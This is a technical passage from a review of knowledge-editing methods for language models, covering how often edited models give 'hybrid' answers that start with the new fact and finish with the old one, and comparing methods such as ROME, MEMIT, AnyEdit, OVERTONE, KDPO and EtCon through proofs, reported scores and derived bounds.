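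A stricter score counts an answer only if every token is the model's top prediction. This score was 0.0% on the questions that the model had answered differently, so it gave no credit for guessed tokens. But it was only 0.5% even on the questions where the answers agreed, because a model may give the same answer in other words, such as "MIT" instead of the full name. This is a smaller problem for edited facts, since the edit trains the model on the exact wording of the target.

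### The first mistake is the same under teacher forcing

Teacher forcing and greedy decoding can give different token match ratios, but on the same prompt they always agree on whether the model gets the whole target right. Write x for the prompt and y₁ to yₘ for the target. In the definitions that Jung and colleagues use, the token that the model generates at position t and its prediction there under teacher forcing are

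$$\hat{y}_t = \arg\max_v P(v \mid x, \hat{y}_1,\dots,\hat{y}_{t-1}), \qquad \tilde{y}_t = \arg\max_v P(v \mid x, y_1,\dots,y_{t-1})$$

The claim is that ỹₜ = yₜ at every target position exactly when ŷₜ = yₜ at every target position.

If every prediction under teacher forcing is correct, the model also generates the whole target correctly. At the first position, teacher forcing and generation both give the model only the prompt, so ŷ₁ = ỹ₁ = y₁. If the model has generated the first t − 1 tokens correctly, the text before position t is the same in both procedures, so ŷₜ = ỹₜ = yₜ. The result follows by induction.

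If the model generates the whole target, it also predicts every target token correctly under teacher forcing. In both cases, the input is the prompt and the correct earlier tokens, so ỹₜ = ŷₜ = yₜ at every position.

The same induction, stopped at the first wrong token, proves that this token occurs at the same position in both procedures, so teacher forcing hides only the errors after it.

This makes it possible to count hybrids without generating any text. Every answer with all tokens right also has its first token right, so for targets of at least two tokens

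$$\text{hybrid rate} = \text{share with the first token right} - \text{share with all tokens right}$$

If 97 of 100 edits get the first token right and 92 get every token right, the remaining five of those 97 are hybrids, including any that stop too early. A careful count would exclude edits whose original answer and target start with the same token, such as "San Diego" and "San Francisco".

No published study appears to report a rate for hybrid answers in this strict sense, or the two shares needed to calculate it. Published results can only narrow the range of possible rates.

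The equivalence holds only if the prompt is the same, including any instructions and chat formatting, and if ties between tokens are resolved the same way. It doesn't cover the text after the target. These conditions matter for comparisons like that of Jung and colleagues, who edited models one fact at a time and tested them after the last edit. On the multi-hop dataset MQuAKE, AlphaEdit scored 91.2% under teacher forcing and 60.4% under greedy decoding on Llama 3.1 8B Instruct, and 98.6% and 20.1% on Qwen2.5 7B Instruct.

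The drop in score doesn't measure how many answers began correctly and then went wrong, because the prompt format and the scoring method also changed. Jung and colleagues edited with a plain unfinished sentence but generated the test answers from a question-and-answer prompt in the model's chat format. They also replaced the token match ratio with a check of whether the output, limited to 16 tokens, contained the target. On Qwen, AlphaEdit's generated answers contained the target more often for reworded questions (38.9%) than for the original prompts (20.1%), which suggests that the prompt format had a large effect.

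### What error counts include

*A Comprehensive Study of Knowledge Editing for Large Language Models* comes closest to a published count of hybrid answers. It sorts the failures of several editing methods on ZsRE, tested with Llama 2 7B Chat, into four types. This table illustrates each type with invented answers for the target "28 November 1973".

| Error type | What the model writes | Invented answer | Hybrid? |
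|---|---|---|---|
| Meaningless tokens | line breaks or repeated letters | a row of line breaks | no |
| Missing tokens | only part of the target | 28 1973 | yes |
| Irrelevant text | text unrelated to the fact | a popular holiday resort | no |
| Partial token replacement | other text in place of key tokens | 28 September 1973 | yes |
| Partial token replacement | other text in place of key tokens | 3 November 1973 | no |

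Partial token replacement was the main type overall. It includes some answers that aren't hybrids because their first token is replaced, like the last one in the table. Some hybrids would also fall under other types. An answer that skips the month counts as missing tokens, and one that starts with "28" and turns into nonsense could count as meaningless. The definitions include no rule for answers that fit two types.

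The ranking of error types differs between methods. FT-L, the version of fine-tuning that trains all the target tokens at one position, produced irrelevant text in 47.3% of its failures, more than any other error. SERAC, which answers questions about edited facts with a small separate model, tended to produce meaningless tokens. AdaLoRA, which fine-tunes a small set of added weights, sometimes left out part of the target.

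These figures are all shares of failures, not of edits, so they are a poor guide to how often a user would meet such an answer. Suppose one method fails on 5% of edits, and 60% of those failures are partial token replacement. Another method fails on 40% of edits, and 30% of those failures are partial token replacement. The first method then produces such answers in 3% of its edits and the second in 12%, even though they make up a larger share of the first method's failures.

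The study attributes partial token replacement to a conflict between the model's old knowledge and the new fact. But the wrong tokens may not come from the original output, so the size of the category doesn't measure how often the old fact came back.

The study also shows the outputs of six methods for one edit, which changes a statue's material from bronze to limestone. Five methods produced "limestone", though two of them then repeated themselves, and AdaLoRA kept "bronze". None of the six outputs is a partial token replacement, which would be unlikely with a target as short as "limestone".

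### An upper limit from a strict score

Jeong and colleagues report the share of edits in which every token is correct, one of the two numbers in the formula above. Their method, KLOD, is a form of fine-tuning that raises the probability of each target token to a set level and is meant to leave the model's other predictions unchanged. They trained 3,000 edits together and scored those with several target tokens as a separate group.

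| Model | Dataset | Targets of several tokens | Token match ratio | All tokens right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B | ZsRE | 2,313 | 99.85% | 99.61% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | ZsRE | 2,313 | 99.90% | 99.57% |
| Llama 3 8B | CounterFact | 40 | 100% | 100% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | CounterFact | 40 | 100% | 100% |

The ZsRE percentages correspond to 9 failures on Llama and 10 on Qwen. Although Jeong and colleagues used teacher forcing, the proof shows that greedy decoding from the same prompts would fail on the same edits. So at most 0.39% of these edits on Llama and 0.43% on Qwen could produce hybrids.

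On average, most of the tokens in a failed answer were correct. On Llama, a loss of 0.15 points in the token match ratio, spread over the 0.39% of edits that failed, means that about 38% of the tokens in a failed answer were wrong. On Qwen, about 23% were wrong. A single wrong token in each answer would produce figures like these, but the scores don't show whether that token came first, so anywhere from none to all of the failed answers could be hybrids.

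These limits are very low, so hybrids aren't an unavoidable result of editing long targets, but the limits don't apply to other methods. KLOD trains each token until its probability reaches 0.85, which always makes it the model's top prediction. If every token in the target reaches that probability, no hybrid is possible on the edit prompt.

Reworded questions are a harder test. KLOD's token match ratio on rephrased ZsRE questions was 86.85% on Llama, but Jeong and colleagues don't report an all-token score for these questions. Hybrids could be much more common when the question is reworded.

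Jeong and colleagues also had Llama generate answers freely, but for only 500 CounterFact edits. They took the text up to the first full stop or line break, ignored capitals, punctuation and articles, and required an exact match. KLOD scored 99.60%, which means two edits failed. At the rate in the full set, only about seven of these 500 targets would have more than one token, so the test provides almost no evidence about hybrids.

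The result for AlphaEdit is more useful because it shows how easily a low exact-match score could mislead. Its exact-match score was 66.60% on the 500 edits, compared with a teacher-forced score of 80.33% on all 3,000. Because so few of the targets are long, hybrids could account for only a point or two of this gap. Much of the rest probably comes from answers that gave the target and kept going, since any extra word before the full stop makes an exact match fail.

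### What the scores for ROME and MEMIT allow

The best evidence on locate-then-edit methods comes from experiments that changed one part of the evaluation at a time. In *The Mirage of Model Editing*, Yang, Sun and colleagues (2025) built QAEdit from three collections of ordinary questions and edited the correct answers into models that had got them wrong. One question is who Grete Stern was married to, and the target answer is "Horacio Coppola". For the controlled comparison, they drew 3,000 questions at random and made each edit on a fresh copy of Llama 3 8B so the edits could not interfere with each other.

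The results for R-ROME, a corrected version of ROME, show how much each part of the evaluation matters. The test prompt was either the question alone or the question with task instructions.

| How the answer was produced and scored | Bare question | With instructions |
|---|---|---|
| Teacher forcing, token match ratio | 98.5% | 93.0% |
| Greedy decoding, cut at the target's length, token match ratio | 96.7% | 85.1% |
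| Greedy decoding, cut at the target's length, judged by GPT-4o-mini | 95.4% | 78.3% |
| Greedy decoding until the model stops, judged by GPT-4o-mini | 47.8% | 55.6% |

The third row gives an upper limit on the share of answers that could be hybrids the judge considered wrong. The output is cut at the target's length, so nothing after the answer can affect the judgement. GPT-4o-mini rejected 4.6% of the answers to the bare question and 21.7% of those with instructions.

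These limits are loose because they include answers that were wrong from the first token, and answers that began with a phrase such as "The answer is" and were cut off before the name. They may also miss hybrids that differ from the target only in spelling, such as "Murin coronavirus" for "Murine coronavirus", if the judge accepted them as correct.

A lower limit on partly correct answers follows from combining the second and third rows, which score the same generated text. On the bare question, 3.3% of the tokens were wrong. If the ratio is an average over answers, as in the formula of Jeong and colleagues, then at most 3.3% of the answers can have had every token wrong. The judge rejected 4.6%, so at least 1.3% were judged wrong with one or more target tokens in the correct position. The same subtraction for the other methods gives:

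| Method | Prompt | Judged wrong | Tokens wrong | Judged wrong but partly correct, at least |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FT-M | bare question | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| FT-M | with instructions | 24.9% | 20.0% | 4.9% |
| ROME | bare question | 4.6% | 3.3% | 1.3% |
| ROME | with instructions | 21.7% | 14.9% | 6.8% |
| MEMIT | bare question | 11.4% | 7.1% | 4.3% |
| MEMIT | with instructions | 29.6% | 21.4% | 8.2% |
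| WISE | bare question | 30.0% | 23.5% | 6.5% |
| WISE | with instructions | 51.8% | 40.8% | 11.0% |
| GRACE | bare question | 0.8% | 0.4% | 0.4% |
| GRACE | with instructions | 99.7% | 96.4% | 3.3% |

WISE and GRACE store edits in added memory and leave the original weights unchanged. The last column depends on the assumption that the judge never rejected an answer identical to the target. The results for FT-M support this assumption, since all its answers to the bare questions matched the target and GPT-4o-mini accepted them all.

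Partly correct answers therefore occur with ROME and MEMIT beyond the few printed examples. With instructions, ROME produced at least 200 of them in 3,000 edits, though they aren't all hybrids. If the target is "Marie Curie" and the model writes "Pierre Curie", the answer is partly correct because its second token matches the target's, but it isn't a hybrid because its first token is wrong. The table doesn't give a minimum for hybrids alone, so their true share could in principle be zero.

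The instructions made partly correct answers more common for every method in the table. For ROME, this fits the explanation that an edit weakens when other words come before the subject's name. The higher share of wrong tokens suggests that more edits also failed at the first token.

ROME's score fell by 1.8 points from teacher forcing to greedy decoding on the bare question, and by 7.9 points with instructions. This drop doesn't measure hybrids either. If the first token is wrong, teacher forcing replaces it with the correct one, so the model can still get the rest right, while greedy decoding continues from the wrong token and may get the whole answer wrong. A hybrid whose only mistake is its last token has the same token match ratio under both procedures.

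### Text added after a complete answer

By far the largest drop in ROME's scores on the bare question comes from letting the model stop by itself. The share of accepted answers fell from 95.4% to 47.8%, because the model often wrote the target and then continued. Yang and colleagues give these examples:

| Question | Edit target | What the edited model wrote |
|---|---|---|
| Who won the first Nobel Prize in physics? | Wilhelm Conrad Röntgen | the name three times in a row |
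| Who was the first lady nominated to the Rajya Sabha? | Mary Kom | Mary Kom, then a statement that she was the first woman boxer to qualify for the Olympics |
| When does April Fools' Day end at noon? | April 1st | April 1st, then "ends at noon on April 2nd" |

None of these outputs is a hybrid, because each starts with the complete target. Some are more harmful than others. A reader can still find the right name in the first, but the third contradicts itself.

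The extra text probably appears because the editing loss covers only the target's tokens, so the edit never trains the model to stop. Instructions helped with this, raising ROME's share of accepted answers by about 8 points when the model stopped by itself, but they lowered it by 17 points at the target's length.

FT-M shows the difference between the two problems most clearly. Its token match ratio on the bare question was 100.0% under both teacher forcing and greedy decoding, so it produced practically no hybrids. But when the model stopped by itself, GPT-4o-mini accepted only 20.2% of the answers. A researcher who saw only the 20.2% could conclude that the edits had failed, although the model had started nearly every answer with the whole target.

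The same caution applies to the paper's best-known result, that six editing methods averaged 38.5% success on Llama 2 7B Chat under realistic conditions, compared with about 96% in earlier evaluations. Most of this difference can't be counted as hybrid answers. But for GRACE and WISE, the two methods whose scores fell furthest, Yang and colleagues attribute the decline mainly to false statements that followed a correct answer.

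The exact scores are also uncertain. With instructions and natural stopping, ROME scored 69.1% on all 10,467 questions that Llama 3 8B originally got wrong, but 55.6% on the sample of 3,000. The gap is too large to be chance with samples of this size, so the two experiments probably differed in some other way, perhaps in the wording of the instructions.

CounterFact is a useful check because almost none of its targets are long enough to produce a hybrid. Yang and colleagues found that scores fell there too, from an average of 96.5% across all their models and methods under the usual evaluation to 55.7% under realistic conditions. ROME's score on Llama 3 8B fell from 99.9% to 87.7%, and hybrids could explain only one or two of those 12 points.

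## Editing methods that act on the whole answer

An edit meant to produce "28 November" can succeed at "28" and still leave "November" less likely than "September". Several newer methods handle the later tokens of an answer more carefully. Some split the target into pieces or change the loss at each token. Others train on text the model generated or edit more of the network.

Developers designed these methods for other problems, such as long texts, reasoning about a new fact, or long series of edits. No published evaluation appears to count hybrid answers before and after applying any of the methods, so a method's ability to prevent them has to be inferred from its procedure and from scores that measure other things.

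### Splitting the target into chunks

AnyEdit, which Jiang and colleagues developed for long answers, gives each part of the target its own vector. It works in four steps:

1. It cuts the target into chunks, either after a fixed number of tokens or at sentence boundaries.
2. For each chunk, it selects the last token before the chunk begins. For the first chunk, this is the last token of the prompt.
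3. It gives the model the prompt and the earlier chunks, and searches for a change to the hidden state at the selected token that makes the next chunk likely.
4. It changes the weights so that the model produces the new hidden states by itself, using the same kind of least-squares update as MEMIT.

For chunk Yₖ, the search in the third step is

$$\delta_k = \arg\min_{\delta}\; -\log P_{h_k+\delta}\left(Y_k \mid X, Y_1,\dots,Y_{k-1}\right)$$

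where X is the prompt and hₖ is the hidden state before the change.

AnyEdit scores much higher than MEMIT on longer texts. Jiang and colleagues edited Llama 3 8B Instruct with texts from AKEW, a benchmark that turns CounterFact edits into short passages. On the questions used for editing, AnyEdit reached a ROUGE-L score of 95.87, compared with 32.20 for MEMIT. On reworded questions, AnyEdit scored about 46 and MEMIT about 16.

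A hybrid could easily go unnoticed in these scores. ROUGE-L measures the longest sequence of words that two texts share in the same order. If the target is "28 November 1973", the answer "28 September 1973" scores 0.67. If the date is part of a 100-word answer and only the month is wrong, the score is 0.99.

With chunks of 40 or 50 tokens, a short name or date still gets a single vector, as it does with MEMIT. The main difference is that the vector is placed at the end of the prompt instead of the end of the subject's name. That could be a disadvantage, because the key there depends on how the relation is worded in the question.

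Shorter chunks would make AnyEdit more relevant. With one-token chunks, the second search would place a vector at "Inter" to make "Miami" likely, which is where the hybrid goes wrong. On long texts, Jiang and colleagues found that smaller chunks were easier to edit but took longer overall, and they recommend 40 tokens as a compromise. One-token chunks could also make the model write "Inter Miami" in sentences about the Italian club, because the key at "Inter" there may resemble the key at "Inter" in a sentence about Messi. A test of this variant would need prompts about the Italian club.

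Su, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *μKE*, point out a weakness in the way AnyEdit separates the chunks. The first vector comes before the whole answer, so it can influence every chunk through attention, but AnyEdit trains it on the first chunk alone. μKE instead trains it on the first chunk, then on the first two together, and so on up to the full target. For a target of N chunks, the loss for the vector before chunk i is

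$$\mathcal{L}_{\mu}(\delta_i) = -\frac{1}{N-i+1}\sum_{k=i}^{N}\lambda_{i,k}\,\log P\left(Y_i,\dots,Y_k \mid X, Y_1,\dots,Y_{i-1}\right)$$

With three chunks and equal weights λ, the first vector's loss counts the chunks in the ratio 3 to 2 to 1. This favours the nearest chunk, since later ones also get their own vectors. In practice the weights aren't quite equal, because μKE gives a longer stretch of text more weight if its gradient points in a different direction from the nearest chunk's. The search would otherwise neglect that stretch.

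Su and colleagues reran AnyEdit and compared it with μKE on UnKEBench. BLEU and ROUGE-L both measure overlap with the target text, but BLEU counts matching short word sequences.

| Model | Score | AnyEdit, edit question | μKE, edit question | AnyEdit, reworded | μKE, reworded |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B | BLEU | 77.91 | 90.24 | 66.29 | 76.72 |
| Llama 3 8B | ROUGE-L | 90.36 | 91.75 | 80.51 | 77.59 |
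| Qwen2.5 7B | BLEU | 86.86 | 96.34 | 64.94 | 75.44 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | ROUGE-L | 91.68 | 97.02 | 71.47 | 75.34 |

μKE improved most of the scores, although ROUGE-L fell on Llama's reworded questions. None of this carries over to short answers. If the target fits into one chunk, the sum in the loss has a single term with a weight of 1, and μKE's loss is the same as AnyEdit's apart from a constant factor. The missing connection between chunks exists only because AnyEdit splits the target. ROME and MEMIT already train their single vector on every token.

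### Smoothing the target at each token

OVERTONE, from Liu and colleagues, changes the training loss, while another method, such as FT-M or LoRA (which trains small additions to the weight matrices), determines which weights to train. It sets a milder goal based on what the model already predicts, rather than pushing the probability of every target token towards 1.

At each position t, it takes the model's current prediction and removes the unlikely tokens, namely those whose score lies more than a set number of standard deviations below the top score. It then mixes the remaining distribution, π_flt, with the correct token:

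$$\pi_{\text{mix}} = \lambda\,\delta_{y_t} + (1-\lambda)\,\pi_{\text{flt}}$$

Here δ puts all the probability on the correct token yₜ. If yₜ is the most likely token in the mixture, the mixture becomes the goal, π_tar. Otherwise, OVERTONE uses δ as the goal, as standard training does. The loss is

$$\mathcal{L} = \sum_{t=1}^{m}\max\left(D_{\mathrm{KL}}\left[\pi_{\text{tar}}\,\|\,\pi_\theta\right],\;\epsilon\right)$$

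where D_KL measures how far the model's prediction π_θ is from the goal. Once the distance at a token falls below ε, that token's loss is constant and it no longer contributes to training.

This sounds well suited to hybrids, because training can concentrate on "November" once "28" is likely enough. But the stopping rule can end training on a token too early. Liu and colleagues set λ to 0.1, and ε to 0.01 for FT-M and 0.05 for the other methods. Suppose that after "28" the model gives "September" a probability of 0.55 and "November" 0.45. The mixture gives "November" 0.505 (0.1 plus 0.9 times 0.45) and "September" 0.495, so it passes the check and becomes the goal. The distance between this goal and the model's prediction is about 0.006, which is below both values of ε. "November" therefore gets no further training while "September" is still the top prediction, and greedy decoding would produce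 the hybrid.

A real training run may skip past this narrow range in one step, and training on the other tokens also moves the weights. In single edits of Llama 2 7B on ZsRE, LoRA scored 100% on the edit prompts both with and without OVERTONE, so on those prompts the gap did no visible harm and there were no hybrids for OVERTONE to remove.

LoRA scored lower with OVERTONE on some other tests. Its score fell from 100% to 94.31% on rephrased ZsRE questions, and from 100% to 97.68% on the edit prompts in WikiBio, where the targets are whole sentences. Both drops could occur because training sometimes stops with a token only just ahead of its rival or just behind it, but Liu and colleagues don't print the failed answers.

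In an ablation, they removed the check on the mixture and always used the mixture, even if it ranked a wrong token first. LoRA's score fell to 95.35% on the ZsRE edit prompts and to 86.51% on rephrasings.

OVERTONE mainly helps the model reason better with the new fact. On questions that follow from a ZsRE edit, adding it to LoRA raised the score from 23.34% to 61.16%.

### Contrasting two continuations of the same prefix

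Rozner and colleagues also change the loss, but they train the model away from the wrong token as well as toward the right one. They start from direct preference optimization (DPO), a common method that trains a model on pairs of answers to make the preferred answer more likely relative to the rejected one. DPO uses a frozen copy of the model to limit how far the weights drift. In knowledge editing, the preferred answer is the edit target and the rejected answer is the model's current output.

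The choice that matters for hybrids is how the model generates the rejected answer. In the example of moving Messi's birthplace to "Milan, Italy", ordinary DPO would let the model write freely and reject "Rosario, Argentina". The adapted version, KDPO, uses teacher forcing. It gives the model "Milan" and rejects whatever the model predicts next. With c for the prompt, y for the target and r for the rejected tokens, the loss is

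$$\mathcal{L} = -\log\sigma\left(\beta\sum_{t=1}^{m}\left[\log\frac{\pi_\theta(y_t\mid c,y_{<t})}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_t\mid c,y_{<t})}-\log\frac{\pi_\theta(r_t\mid c,y_{<t})}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(r_t\mid c,y_{<t})}\right]\right)$$

Here σ is the logistic function, β sets the strength of the preference, π_ref is the frozen copy, and y with the subscript <t stands for the target tokens before position t. Both terms condition on the target's earlier tokens, so the right and wrong continuations compete after the same prefix. The effect on the second token is as follows:

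| Model's prediction after "Milan" | Ordinary DPO | KDPO |
|---|---|---|
| Argentina | raises "Italy" after "Milan", lowers "Argentina" after "Rosario" | raises "Italy" and lowers "Argentina", both after "Milan" |
| Italy | the same as above | changes nothing, because the two terms cancel |

In the first row, the model is about to write the hybrid "Milan, Argentina", and KDPO trains directly against it. Ordinary DPO lowers the probability of "Argentina" in a context the edited model should never reach, and Rozner and colleagues warn that this may damage the true connection between Rosario and Argentina. In the second row, KDPO avoids training a token the model already gets right.

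KDPO runs for up to ten cycles of eight training steps. At the start of each cycle, it generates the model's current predictions under teacher forcing and ends the edit if they match the target at every position. An edit that ends this way can't produce a hybrid on the same prompt, because teacher forcing and greedy decoding always agree on whether a whole target is correct. The average KDPO edit took four cycles and 29 steps.

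The guarantee can fail if an edit runs out of cycles or is undone by later edits. KDPO also stops training a token once it is ahead, even if only narrowly. If "Italy" leads "Argentina" by 0.51 to 0.49 at the start of a cycle, the two terms cancel and the lead may stay that small, so a reworded question could reverse it. KLOD's threshold of 0.85 leaves a much wider margin.

Rozner and colleagues edited a model many times in a row and tested it at the end. On ZsRE with Llama 3 8B, KDPO's edit success was 88.4% after 100 edits, compared with 87.6% for FT-M. After 500 edits, KDPO scored 87.8% and FT-M scored 79.5%. On Llama 2 7B, FT-M matched KDPO even after 500 edits (92.3% and 92.1%). These scores don't show where an answer went wrong.

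The printed examples are more informative, because Rozner and colleagues give the model's output before the edit as well as the target and the output afterwards. These come from Llama 2 7B after 100 ZsRE edits:

| Question | Before the edit | Edit target | Ordinary DPO | MEMIT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mother of Anthony Delon | ida Delon | Alma Delon | Anthonyida Delon | Al Del Jr |
| Team of Petteri Nummelin | us Blue Jackbers | Columbus Blue Bombers | Olympicus Blue Jackbers | A Blue bers |
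| League that Southern California Fusion joined | L W Division | USL First Division | correct | USL Division |

KDPO produced the whole target in all three cases. "Jackbers" strongly suggests that the evaluation used teacher forcing. The model apparently continued "Blue" with "Jack", as in the real team, the Columbus Blue Jackets. The evaluation then replaced "Jack" with the target's own token, and the model completed "Bombers" with "bers".

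Two of MEMIT's answers look like hybrids. "USL Division" starts correctly but omits "First". "Al Del Jr" starts correctly if the tokenizer splits "Alma" into "Al" and "ma", as the other outputs suggest. Neither answer contains a wrong token that clearly comes from the model's output before the edit.

The DPO answer about Delon's mother comes closer to showing that the old continuation survived. Given "Al" as the first token, the model predicted "ida" next both before and after the edit. But after the edit its own first token was "Anthony", so a user would not have seen "Alida Delon". If the same had happened after an edit that got "Al" right, the answer would have been a hybrid ending with the old continuation. Rozner and colleagues chose these examples as illustrations, so they can't show how often this happens or how much KDPO reduces it.

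### Rewarding complete answers

All the methods so far supply correct earlier tokens during training. *EtCon* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2026) adds a second stage in which the model trains on answers it wrote itself.

In the first stage, the unedited model writes a chain of reasoning for the question, and EtCon replaces the final answer with the edit target. EtCon discards reasoning that contradicts the new answer, then fine-tunes selected MLP layers on the resulting text. It stops raising a token's probability once that probability has grown by a set factor.

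The second stage uses GRPO (group relative policy optimization), a form of reinforcement learning. The edited model writes several complete answers to each question. A reward function scores each answer for accuracy, format, absence of extra text, and consistency between reasoning and conclusion. Training then favours answers that score above the average of their group. For answer i out of n, the advantage is

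$$A_i = R_i - \frac{1}{n}\sum_{j=1}^{n}R_j$$

In an invented example of how this would affect a hybrid, seven of a group's eight answers are the hybrid "Inter Milan", with a reward of 0, and one is the correct "Inter Miami", with a reward of 1. The average reward is 0.125, so the correct answer has an advantage of 0.875 and each of the others has −0.125. All eight answers start with "Inter" and their advantages add up to zero, so they initially cancel at the first token. The training signal then falls entirely on the second token, where it raises the probability of "Miami" and lowers that of "Milan".

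This only works if the model sometimes writes the right answer. If "Miami" has a probability of 1% after "Inter", about 92% of such groups won't contain it, and every answer in those groups will get the same accuracy reward.

That is probably why GRPO did so little without an edit in Li and colleagues' control experiment, which used Llama 3 8B Instruct on ZsRE. In the same experiment, they also added GRPO to two existing editing methods. The edited models had received 1,000 edits one after another. They generated answers freely until they stopped on their own, and a language model judged the answers.

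| Starting point | Correct before GRPO | Correct after GRPO | Reworded, before | Reworded, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No edit | 2.8% | 5.2% | 2.4% | 4.7% |
| FT-M | 16.6% | 62.9% | 15.5% | 52.7% |
| AlphaEdit | 18.7% | 50.4% | 14.0% | 38.7% |

The control shows that GRPO did not simply teach the model the new facts. Li and colleagues conclude that an edit can store a fact that the model fails to use when it writes freely. They attribute this to a mismatch between training, which supplies correct earlier tokens, and generation, which does not.

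This can't cause the first mistake in a direct answer to the edit prompt, because the model's own text matches the target until then. It is a more plausible explanation when the model writes its own introduction or reasoning before the answer, because that text will differ from any text used in the edit.

This evaluation would count a hybrid as wrong, so GRPO could have repaired some. But the scores also reflect answers that were wrong from the first token and answers that gave the target and then added something false. On Qwen2.5 7B Instruct, EtCon answered 59.6% of the CounterFact prompts correctly, and no other editing method exceeded 3.2%. Almost every CounterFact target has one token, so repaired hybrids can explain almost none of that difference. On ZsRE, where most targets are longer, EtCon reached 69.4% and the best other method 15.9%. Li and colleagues would have to compare the answers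 generated before and after GRPO token by token to find out how many of those extra correct answers had been hybrids.

### Editing low and high layers

ROME and MEMIT change weights in the lower and middle layers, but Xie and colleagues found that attention heads in later layers can help bring back the original answer. JEEP (2025) edits both the lower layers, which enriches the information about the new answer, and the later layers, which raises that answer's probability.

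In principle, the high-layer change could counteract a late return of the original answer. To prevent a hybrid answer, it would have to do this after "28" as well as at the end of the prompt. If it took effect only at the end of the prompt, it would make "28" more likely without affecting the choice between "November" and "September". A useful test would compare the probabilities of the two months after "28" with only the low-layer change and with both changes.

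### Costs and side effects

The developers report different drawbacks and test different side effects, so the methods in this table can't be ranked. Locality is the score on questions whose answers an edit should not change.

| Method | Extra cost | Reported effect on the rest of the model |
|---|---|---|
| AnyEdit | 24.7% more editing time on average | no locality test |
| OVERTONE | a small calculation over the vocabulary for each target token | locality of LoRA on ZsRE with Llama 2 rose from 30.44% to 87.20% |
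| KDPO | a second copy of the model in memory | average on three general benchmarks fell from 62.76 to 61.86 after 500 edits to Llama 2 |
| GRPO after FT-M | several complete answers for each question | locality on ZsRE with Llama 3 fell from 29.3% to 24.9% |

Adding AnyEdit to MEMIT raised the average time for an UnKEBench edit from 16.37 to 21.14 seconds, a small increase in absolute terms. KDPO did less damage than ordinary DPO, which lowered the benchmark average to 58.68 after the same 500 edits. GRPO's loss of locality is small compared with its gain in correct answers, but FT-M had reduced locality from 38.6% before GRPO began.

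For short answers, the safeguard that takes the least computation may be KDPO's stopping rule without the rest of the method. ROME's search already computes the probability of every token at each target position, so checking that the correct token is ahead by a comfortable margin would add almost no work. A second check would have to follow the weight update, because the new weights may reproduce only part of the vector that passed the first check. Neither check would cover reworded questions unless the editor included some.
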